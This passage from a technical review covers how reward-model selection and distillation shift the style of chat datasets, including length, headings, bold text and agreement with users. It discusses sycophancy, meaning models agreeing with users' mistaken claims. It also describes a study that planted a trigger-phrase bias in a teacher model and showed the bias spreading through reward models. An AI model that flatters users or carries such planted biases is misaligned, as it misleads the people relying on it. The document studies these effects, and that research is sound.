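Shapira and colleagues trace the preference to the people who label the comparisons. Take one prompt containing a mistake, and let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing answer $y_1$ to a correcting answer $y_0$. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds over all such pairs,

$$B(x) = E_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

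In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters' choices follow that model, a reward model trained on unlimited data scores agreeing answers higher than corrections by exactly $B(x)$ on average. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, agreeing answers score about 0.41 points higher. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model only roughly, agreeing answers still score higher on average as long as the raters' bias toward them is large compared with the error of the fit.

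Because $B$ averages log-odds, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. In an invented example, nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons but have a slightly lower average score than corrections. Best-of-n selection would still favor agreement, because the ordinary agreeing answers outscore every correction and the bad one is never kept.

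Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also hold the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people prefer agreement in three public datasets of human choices. It used a language model to grade each answer on a scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it, and to judge whether the claim was valid. In many comparisons the two answers got the same grade. When one was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's comparisons and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in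 five countries. In Anthropic's data, people favor longer answers by about the same margin.

Much of this preference is for answers that agree with users who are right. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
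| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery. In the last row, Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users of the site, clearly favored validation of moral claims that the grader considered invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the opposite. This difference is compatible with the conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

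A reward model might become sycophantic even if raters rewarded agreement only where it was warranted. Shapira and colleagues' derivation lets the score of every answer vary freely, so labels on one prompt don't affect the scores for another. But a real network generalizes across prompts. If agreeing answers are usually preferred because most users are right, it may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. This could explain a preference for agreeing with factual mistakes even if no rater endorsed one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw a similar implication from their counts, but those counts describe labels and don't show what a reward model learns from them.

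### Opinions and praise

Opinion questions may have no correct answer, so reward models have to be judged against people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their rewriting test to questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the four reward models chose it about as often or slightly less.

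The three chat models that served as judges in the vagueness test picked the sycophantic version much more often than the reward models did, in about 75 to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaced a reward model with one of these judges would probably get a dataset with more sycophantic answers, at least on questions of this kind.

Reward models choose the agreeing answer about as often as people do, but they are poor at predicting when people will prefer it. Later in the study, the uncorrected reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. When people's choices are evenly split, choices unrelated to theirs would differ on 50% of pairs, so the reward models did only about nine points better than chance.

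The pairs also mix agreement with flattery. In the printed example, the user asks about the health benefits of exercise without stating an opinion, and the sycophantic answer praises the question. Readers might accept a compliment but object to an answer that endorses a bad argument, or the reverse, and the results don't separate the two.

Newer work suggests that language-model judges differ in whether they favor sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three chat models rank answers according to Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy. They scored the answers on 89 behaviors and estimated how much each behavior contributed to the rankings. To avoid treating every agreement as sycophantic, they compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Sycophancy counted in an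 answer's favor when Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, made almost no difference with Qwen3 14B, and counted against the answer with GPT-OSS 20B.

The judge's instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound harmless, such as empathy and social harmony, but tend to make a judge reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values rather than suppressing them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. This effect is small, given that they chose the values to produce it.

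### The net effect on a set of prompts

Selection raises agreement on some prompts and lowers it on others, so its net effect on a dataset depends on the mix of prompts. The Gaussian approximation used earlier for headings can give a rough estimate of that effect.

Suppose a reward model scores answers that agree with the user half a standard deviation higher on 35% of prompts and half a standard deviation lower on the other 65%. If 40% of the candidates for each prompt agree with the user, best-of-8 selection raises the share of agreeing answers by 17 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 17 in the second. Over the whole dataset, agreement falls by about five points.

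Now suppose that half the candidates in the smaller group agree with the user, but only 5% do in the larger one. Selection raises agreement by 18 points in the smaller group but lowers it by only about three in the larger one, because few candidates agreed to begin with. Agreement across the dataset rises by about four points, even though the reward model is the same.

The second case seems more realistic, because a misconception that causes errors in the reward model is likely to cause errors in the teacher too, while a teacher that reliably answers a question correctly will correct the user in nearly every candidate. We therefore can't tell from the 30 to 40% figure whether best-of-n makes a dataset more sycophantic, even for factual questions. Shapira and colleagues report the direction for the two groups of prompts separately, and calculating the overall effect would also require knowing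 how often the teacher's candidates disagree with one another.

Some candidate answers will agree with the user regardless of the reward model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even before any chat training, placing a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question shifted every model's answer probabilities. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version after chat training. Measuring the reward model's effect would therefore require comparing how often sycophantic answers appear in the finished dataset and in the teacher's unselected answers.

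For advice and opinion questions, it is uncertain whether reward models favor or penalize agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models showed no general preference for the agreeable version, but their test used rewritten pairs. No study here measured how often the answers an open reward model selected agreed with someone describing a quarrel with a friend or a plan to quit a job. Chatbot Arena voters favored validation of mistaken moral claims more strongly than validation of valid factual ones, so a reward model trained on such votes could be more sycophantic on personal questions than the factual tests suggest.

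## Do the biases build up in distilled datasets and in the models trained on them?

A reward model's preference builds up if each student writes the candidates for the next round, but not if the developer keeps selecting answers from the same teacher, however many prompts go into the dataset. The preference can also pass from one project to another when a developer trains a second reward model on answers that the first one selected. Simple arithmetic shows how fast a feature can spread, but measurements on real chat data are scarce, and most results for trained models come from preference training, not distillation.

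### The same preference applied once or repeatedly

Suppose that 20% of a teacher's answers to every prompt have headings. A reward model chooses between two candidates, and when only one of them has headings, it picks that one 60% of the time. Write $p$ for the share of candidates with headings and $q$ for the 60%. Both candidates have headings with probability $p^2$ and exactly one does with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the share among the chosen answers is

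$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

One round therefore raises the rate from 20% to 23.2%. The table shows later rounds under three policies. The first selects from the original teacher's answers in every round. The second uses each student as the next teacher. The third does the same as the second, but fills half of each dataset with unselected answers from the original teacher.

| Rounds | Same teacher | Student becomes teacher | Student becomes teacher, half the data unselected |
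|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 39.5% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 93.8% | 23.6% |

With a fixed teacher, selecting answers five times gives five datasets in which 23.2% of answers have headings, and pooling the datasets doesn't change that share. Self-training nearly doubles the original share in five rounds, and the share grows fastest when about half of the answers have headings.

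These figures assume that each student exactly reproduces the share in its training data and that the reward model's preference stays at 60%. The second assumption is a little too strong for an ordinary reward model. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the teacher's scores for a prompt. The better of two answers has the distribution $F^2$, a perfect student reproduces it, and the better of two of that student's answers has $F^4$. After five rounds the distribution is $F^{32}$, the same as best-of-32 selection from the original teacher. If scores are normally distributed and headings add a fixed bonus large enough to win 60% of mixed pairs in the first round, the share after five rounds is about 34%, not 39.5%, because the bonus decides fewer comparisons once most of the surviving answers score well.

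Repeated selection also needs fewer samples, since five rounds of two candidates take ten per prompt instead of 32. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes a method that uses this saving by repeatedly distilling a best-of-2 model to approximate selection from a larger set. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a version in which the model that supplies the candidates moves only part of the way toward the newest student each round.

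Several rounds of selection can move a feature further than one round can. One round of best-of-64 can shift it by at most about 2.5 standard deviations. Five perfect rounds are equivalent to a single selection from about a billion candidates, for which the same formula gives a limit of about 6.3 standard deviations.

### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens if the rounds never stop. They had image generators in mind, whose users often see four pictures and keep one, so their model of selection is noisier than best-of-n. The current model produces $K$ samples, and sample $x_k$ wins with probability

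$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

The next model trains on the selected answers. The headings example fits this scheme exactly, with $K = 2$ and a reward of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for answers with headings and 0 for answers without them.

Their central inequality says how much the average of $e^r$ must rise in each round $t$:

$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}] \ge E_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

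Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. In the example, the first-round rise is guaranteed to be at least 0.013 and is actually 0.016. The average keeps rising as long as rewards vary. It can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so it converges to that value and the variance goes to zero.

The proof requires that rewards have an upper bound, that the first model sometimes produces samples with rewards arbitrarily close to it, and that each new model matches the distribution of the winners perfectly. If the first model gives positive probability to the maximum itself, Ferbach and colleagues also show that the end state is the first model restricted to its highest-reward samples, in their original proportions. A feature found in every top-scoring answer would become universal, and one found in a third of them would settle at a third, however common it had been in lower-scoring answers.

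Reward models rarely give two different chat answers exactly the same score, so in that end state a perfect student would give only one answer to each prompt. Developers stop long before this, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to the direction of change than to the final result.

Suppose each training set combines winners with samples from a fixed reference, either real data or the first model. The average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting value, but if winners make up less than $1/K$ of the data, the model can only move a limited distance from the reference, however many rounds follow. With $K = 2$ and one-third winners, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69. With eight candidates, winners would have to make up less than an eighth of the data. This condition is sufficient, but the model can also level off without meeting it. The last column of the table, with $K = 2$ and one-half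 winners, is just outside the theorem's range and still levels off at 23.6%.

Ferbach and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial two-dimensional data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 selected by reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. This reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions drifted further apart with each round. When they mixed in real images, the proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

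The confidence experiment is the better analogy for chat. A reward model may never have learned to value headings, but if the answers it scores highest tend to have them, repeated selection will make headings more common. The image results can't show how quickly this would happen in a language model.

The bold-text experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to that, although they used DPO. Three rounds with fresh candidates increased bold text much more than one pass over the same 60,000 prompts. The first round, on only 20,000 prompts, produced about as much format bias as the whole single pass. Replacing the teacher therefore added much more bias than tripling the data from a fixed teacher, as in the table.

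### When a useless word comes with the better answers

A feature can spread even if the reward model gives it lower scores. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by planting a bias in the model that writes the candidate answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI" whether or not it was relevant, and the other half were worse and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on the best and worst answers to each prompt.

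In 41.2% of these comparisons only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79.4% of the time. The new reward model had the opposite preference and gave the answer that mentioned AI a higher score in 76.9% of similar pairs. The labels it learned from reflected quality, but when only one answer in a pair mentioned AI, that answer was nearly always the one labeled better.

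Best-of-16 selection with this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 20% to 60%. Training with PPO (a common reinforcement learning method) or DPO raised it from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-n selection also increased nine other planted habits, including promoting Tesla or Coca-Cola and praising military discipline.

Hahm and colleagues then repeated the selection with four outside reward models, including one from Skywork. In matched pairs, all four gave the version without the word a higher score, but the word still became more common as n grew. A prediction based on these pairs would have had the wrong direction, because best-of-n also spreads features that accompany high scores without causing them.

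Comparison with readers' choices wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a survey that used the same labelling procedure, people also favored the answers with the word, because those answers were better. If careful readers had picked from the same candidates, their selections would have mentioned AI far more often than the teacher's ordinary output, so little of the increase would have counted as an artifact by that standard.

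In a version without the trigger phrase, the share of answers mentioning AI was 45.4% for a single sample, 65.0% for the best of two, and 97.2% for the best of 16. By the formula for two candidates, the answer with the word must have won about 90% of mixed pairs, far more than the 60% in the headings example. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

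Nobody has shown that a link this clear-cut arises in ordinary training, and Hahm and colleagues leave that question open. Weaker links are plausible. For example, a teacher model might use headings mostly in answers with a lot of content, or hedge mostly in answers that are wrong. Selecting for quality alone would then change how common headings and hedges are.

### Reward models trained on another reward model's choices

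The same experiments show how selected data can pass a bias on. Hahm and colleagues used PPO to train two models that had no planted link, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with reward models that had learned from the tainted comparisons. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The effect is much smaller than in the original model, but it came entirely through the reward model. In a related best-of-n test, tainted comparisons were enough to pass on the bias when they made up 5% of a reward model's training data.

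Public datasets get reused in this way. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built preference data by sampling several answers to each prompt and labeling the one a reward model scored highest "chosen" and the one it scored lowest "rejected". *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes selecting 59,539 Magpie comparisons to train new reward models. The selection kept the top 30% of comparisons in math and in coding and the top 10% of the rest, ranked by the average score their answers got from ArmoRM, the reward model that almost always favored bold text in the formatting tests. The four reward models that preferred longer and more structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests were trained on a slightly later version of the resulting Skywork collection.

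None of this proves that a bias toward bold text or length was passed along the chain. ArmoRM's average score determined which comparisons were kept, not which answer won. Also, half of the kept comparisons are math problems, and fewer than 8% are requests for advice.

Reuse doesn't necessarily strengthen a bias, either. A new reward model that exactly recovers the old one's ranking will prefer headings just as often. But labelling only the best and worst answers makes the feature a stronger predictor of which answer wins. With five candidates per prompt and the normal scores from the headings example, a feature that wins 60% of random mixed pairs wins about 70% of the mixed pairs in the new data. A network that learns obvious features faster than subtle ones could become more biased than the reward model that labelled its data. Zhao and colleagues' reward models exaggerated human annotators'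 preference for longer answers in a similar way. The search for this topic found no measurements of a second generation of reward models.

### Counts from finished datasets

A limited search found no audit of an open chat dataset that measures length, Markdown use, hedging and agreement with the user before and after selection.

Magpie's filtered datasets are built using reward scores, but the raw data has only one answer per prompt, so the filters select prompt-answer pairs and never compare different answers to the same prompt. The last step in building the widely used 300,000-example sets is to keep the longest answers. Because this explicit rule selects for length, the length of the answers is not evidence about the reward model.

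The dataset described in *PIKA* uses best-of-n selection. GPT-4o wrote expert-level questions and several answers to each, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose among them. The 30,000 selected answers average about 5,300 characters (roughly 1,300 tokens), much longer than those in comparable datasets. Selection can explain only a small part of this, because the chosen answers were just 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. If the reward model's choices were reversed, the average would still be about 4,900 characters. Most of the length must come from GPT-4o and from questions that call for long answers.

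Meta has described using hand-written rules to remove stylistic habits from its data. According to the Llama 3 report, early rounds of mostly model-generated data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks. The developers also identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced how often they appeared. The report gives no counts and doesn't attribute these habits to the reward model. They could equally have come from the models that wrote the answers, and selection by two of the three open reward models in the formatting tests would have made emojis rarer. Still, Meta's developers found it necessary to correct style in data that had already gone through selection.

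### What students pick up

The studies found in the same limited search cover only parts of the path from a reward model's scores to a distilled dataset and then to a student model. None of them follows one feature along the whole path, and none compares the style of students trained on top-scored answers with that of students trained on randomly chosen ones.

Student models learn reply length from relatively few examples. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained a Llama 2 model on the 1,000 longest answers in a public collection of 52,000, and that model wrote longer replies than one trained on the whole collection. But the training data didn't fully determine reply length. One of the trained models wrote progressively shorter replies over most of its training, while their quality, as judged by another model, kept improving.

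*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) comes closest to testing this directly. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, for short dialogues and for summaries, and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model ranked them. This appears to be the same reward model that strongly favored length in Fein and colleagues' tests. Student models then trained on the results in several ways, including plain fine-tuning on the top-scored answer, as in distillation.

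A student that imitated best-of-8 perfectly would beat the original model eight times out of nine (89%), with the reward model as judge. Plain fine-tuning produced only a marginal improvement. A student that picks up so little of the gain in score probably picks up little of the accompanying change in style too. In that case, growth from 20% to 39.5% in five rounds would be too fast for students like these, though larger students or ones trained for longer might imitate better.

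Other training methods changed length much more. At high win rates, DPO and a related method, IPO, nearly doubled the average length of answers. The paper's own method, which combines plain fine-tuning with an IPO term that contrasts the best answer with the worst, came much closer to the scores of true best-of-n selection and changed length very little. A small change is about what one would expect from the selection itself, since the within-prompt correlation of +0.168 for the DeBERTa model on chat prompts in Fein and colleagues' data implies that best-of-8 lengthens answers by about 0.24 standard deviations. Most of the doubling therefore seems to come from how DPO and IPO learn, since they can raise the probability of very long answers that were never in the data. Results from preference training, including those on bold text, may well overstate the effect of distilling the same selections.

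Two other studies found longer answers after training on a language model's judgments, again with methods that contrast better and worse answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO models whose training pairs were labeled differently. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the one trained on a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer. *Small But Funny* (2024) trained a small model to rewrite text humorously, with a larger model as teacher and critic. The critic favored longer text, and the small model's outputs could grow to almost twice the length of the input, mainly after long training with a ranking objective.

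Imperfect imitation can strengthen a feature as well as weaken it. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested nine language models and found that ordinary fine-tuning narrows the range of their answers. They attribute part of this to students neglecting patterns that are rare in the training data. They measured overall variety, not individual features, but the finding suggests that a student might use headings less often than its training data does if they appear in 23% of examples, and more often if they appear in 70%. Over several rounds, this would slow the spread of a feature while it is uncommon and speed it up once most answers have it.

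## How does selection by a correctness check differ?

A correctness check usually shifts style less than best-of-n selection with a reward model, because it doesn't rank the answers that pass. Once an answer is correct, its length, layout and tone don't affect whether it is kept, so the dataset largely keeps the teacher's style. The shift can still be large when the teacher seldom gets a question right, or when the developer adds a second rule for choosing among the correct answers.

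### The pass-or-fail formula

Suppose a teacher answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $g$ again be the amount of some feature. The developer samples $n$ answers and keeps one of the correct ones at random. If no answer is correct, the developer drops the prompt.

Each correct candidate is an independent draw from the teacher's correct answers to that prompt, and picking one of them at random doesn't change that. The feature's average in the kept answer is therefore $E[g \mid c=1] = E[gc]/p$. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(g,c) = E[gc] - p\,E[g]$, subtracting the ordinary average gives

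$$E[g \mid c=1] - E[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,c)}{p} = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The last step uses the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail variable, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The symbol $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation between the feature and correctness, and $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation among the candidates. Unlike the Gaussian formula for best-of-n, this formula is exact for any distribution of the feature.

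The increase in length doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If lengths have a spread of 80 tokens, length has a correlation of 0.10 with correctness, and 50% of answers pass, the kept answer is on average 8 tokens longer than an ordinary one, whether the developer samples 4 answers or 64. In the earlier best-of-64 example, the same spread and a correlation of 0.10 between length and score gave an increase of 19 tokens. This comparison assumes that length is as strongly correlated with correctness as with the reward model's score, but in practice the two correlations can differ in size and even in sign.

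The pass rate matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same spread and correlation.

| Pass rate | Shift in length | Prompt survives with n = 8 | Prompt survives with n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 tokens | almost always | almost always |
| 50% | 8 tokens | 99.6% | almost always |
| 20% | 16 tokens | 83% | almost always |
| 5% | 35 tokens | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 80 tokens | 8% | 47% |

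When fewer than about 15% of answers pass, the correctness check shifts length more than best-of-64 did in the example. Keeping only one answer in 20 is severe selection, even if the rule has nothing to do with style.

The last two columns show how n can still affect a dataset. Sampling more answers brings in harder prompts, and if those need longer answers, the dataset's average length rises even though the shift for each prompt stays the same. When every sampled answer is wrong, a developer could also keep a random one instead of dropping the prompt. Doing so multiplies the shift by $1-(1-p)^{n-1}$, which approaches one as n grows.

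As an example of a yes-or-no feature, suppose 40% of candidate answers have headings, and answers with headings are correct 60% of the time while the others are correct 50% of the time. Then 54% of all candidates pass the check, and 24/54, or 44%, of those have headings. The ten-point difference in accuracy raises the share of answers with headings by only about four points.

Repeating the correctness check adds little after the first round. A student that reproduced the selected answers perfectly would get every training prompt right, so a second round would remove nothing. One round would therefore reach the end state that Ferbach and colleagues derive for endless selection, where only the highest-reward answers remain. Real students keep making mistakes, so later rounds can shift the style further, but a preference can build up much less than when a reward model ranks every answer.

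### The teacher's style passes through

A correctness check won't remove any differences in style between different teachers' correct answers. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* by giving the same 1.89 million prompts to three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before the final answer. Each model answered each prompt repeatedly until an answer scored at least 0.9 on an automatic check. They then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one on each teacher's answers.

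On math prompts, one teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, wrote many answers shorter than 1,024 tokens and many longer than 10,240. DeepSeek-R1's answers were mostly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table gives average lengths in tokens for the whole training sets and for the students' answers on three benchmarks.

| | AM-Thinking-v1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3,757 | 4,197 | 3,785 |
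| Student on MATH500 | 3,496 | 6,429 | 3,613 |
| Student on AIME 2025 (competition math) | 18,199 | 16,976 | 13,496 |
| Student on LiveCodeBench (programming) | 23,427 | 13,577 | 30,731 |

The students learned different habits from answers that had passed the same check, but the average length of the training data did not reliably predict those habits. Qwen3's data was the longest, and its student wrote the longest answers on MATH500 but by far the shortest on programming tasks. Some of the difference in length may come from failed attempts that ran on toward the limit of 49,152 tokens, since the students' accuracy also varied, from 52.8% to 72.2% on AIME 2025.

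Not all of this data passed a strict correctness check. A reward model scored the general chat examples, which make up 41.8% of the data. The developers also removed answers with high perplexity, meaning those that another language model predicted poorly, and used a different cutoff for each teacher. Tian and colleagues interpret low perplexity as a sign of quality, but the filter also favors familiar wording.

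If the check changes style so little, leaving it out shouldn't change style much either. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a series of open datasets for training reasoning models, compares students trained on verified and unverified versions of its first dataset. Verification may have lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter student and raised that of the 32-billion one. The third dataset uses no verification. These accuracy results don't test the prediction about style.

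### Are correct answers shorter than wrong ones?

The direction of the shift in length depends on whether the teacher's correct answers to a question are shorter or longer than its wrong ones. Recent evidence comes mainly from reasoning models, and the lengths are mostly for the models' reasoning, which a chat user may never read.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They compared the accuracy of choosing the attempt with the shortest working, the one with the longest, or one at random. The table shows accuracy averaged over three math competitions with 30 problems each.

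| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The question sets also included difficult science questions. The longest attempt was less accurate than a random one in all 16 combinations of model and question set, while the shortest was more accurate than a random one in 12. The evidence that very long attempts tend to fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shortest ones tend to succeed.

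These figures allow a rough estimate of how a correctness check would change length. The longest and shortest of 20 attempts are about 3.7 standard deviations apart on average. If accuracy falls linearly between them, keeping every correct attempt would shorten the working by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the model. This effect is small and opposite to that of most of the open reward models, which prefer longer answers. Their within-prompt correlations on chat predicted that best-of-64 would increase length by up to 0.39 standard deviations. The two predictions concern different kinds of text, so a check might not shorten ordinary chat answers at all.

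In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared 16 attempts per question from ten reasoning models and found that length correlated negatively with correctness in most cases. They first subtracted each question's average length, so the result isn't caused by hard questions drawing both longer answers and more errors. The correlation was more consistent on harder competition problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer reasoning.

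They suggest that length matters mainly because long attempts contain more abandoned lines of reasoning. The share of steps spent on abandoned lines predicted errors more reliably than length did. When they cut the last abandoned line out of wrong attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and let the model continue, it reached the right answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% when the line was left in. If they are right, a correctness check should favor attempts with fewer abandoned lines, which is a gain in quality rather than a style bias.

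A correlation between length and accuracy can also miss part of the pattern. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped math questions by how often Qwen3 models solved them. Accuracy hardly varied with length on questions that the models solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked when an attempt was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and fell for shorter and longer attempts. A correctness check would therefore remove very short and very long attempts on these questions, narrowing the range of lengths more than it moved the average. Part of the peak may come from the method, because He and colleagues measured each attempt's distance from the average length of the correct ones. Correct attempts are bound to be close to their own average, especially when there are few of them.

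Studies that pool different questions often find larger differences. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 is 93.3% among attempts of middling length and 44.4% among the longest tenth. The drop is smaller for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose longest tenth is 84.4% correct, a few points below its best. *Medmarks* (2026) shows that models generally write more on medical questions they get wrong, and *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer working in wrong answers on three datasets. Because these figures are pooled, they overstate the effect of a check that chooses among answers to one question.

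### Formats, lost prompts and lucky guesses

A program has to find the result in an answer before it can check it, so the answer's format affects whether it passes. Suppose a teacher puts the result in a box in 70% of its correct answers and the checker reads only boxed results. Every answer in the dataset will have a box, even though the unboxed correct answers were just as good. The pass-or-fail formula covers this case if $c$ records what the checker accepts instead of what is correct.

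Developers can reduce the effect by extracting answers more leniently. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for controlling robots, describes using a language model to extract the answer when the ordinary rules fail, so that correct answers aren't penalized for their format. Tian and colleagues also used a small language model as a second check on math answers. Feng and colleagues added extra answer templates to their parser because the smaller models often ignored the requested one. Without such measures, a strict parser would have favored models and answers that follow formatting instructions.

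A check also removes prompts. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, kept a prompt only if at least one of eight answers was correct. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, ran each prompt four times and dropped those the model always or never solved. Under that rule, a question the model solves half the time has an 87.5% chance of being kept, while one it solves nine times in ten has only a 34% chance. The remaining questions are of middling difficulty, and the answers will have the length and layout such questions need.

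Some projects choose difficult prompts partly to get longer answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, reduced the number of easy and medium questions because they expected harder ones to lengthen the trained model's reasoning. This choice of prompts affects length before anyone compares two answers to the same prompt.

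Finally, a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. For example, a teacher that knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest would get 40% of them right. Half of the answers that pass would then be lucky guesses, with reasoning the teacher made up to support them. A student trained on these answers would learn to argue fluently for conclusions it has no grounds for. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 tried to prevent this by sampling four answers per question and favoring questions on which the retained answers agreed. It also used a language model to grade the reasoning.

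In programming, weak tests have a similar effect to guessing, because a faulty program can pass them. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compares copies of Qwen3-4B trained on different sets of 5,000 solutions. The copy trained on solutions that passed a demanding set of tests lost some accuracy on its first attempt, but less than copies trained on incorrect or randomly chosen solutions. It improved when allowed five or ten attempts. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, training with the demanding tests made the model better overall, while training with an older, weaker set made it worse.

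### A second rule brings a preference back

Any rule that ranks the correct answers restores the logic of best-of-n selection, with those answers as the candidates.

With only eight candidates and a pass rate of 50%, about four answers are correct. Always keeping the shortest of four shortens the result by about 1.03 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 80 tokens, that is 82 tokens, ten times the shift from the check itself in the first example.

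Xie and colleagues use such a rule on purpose. They train agents that answer questions by searching the web, and they object to keeping any correct search regardless of how wasteful it was, because the student then learns to be wasteful too. For each correct attempt of length $L$, they compute

$$r_{\text{len}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct attempt at the same question. The shortest attempt gets 1, and one twice as long gets 0.54. They compute the same quantity for the number of searches, multiply the two, and keep the attempt with the highest product.

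After fine-tuning on these attempts, one of the models, Tongyi-DeepResearch, wrote 4% to 25% fewer tokens per question on four benchmarks. It ran fewer searches on two of the benchmarks and more on the other two. These figures compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of training on correct searches in general.

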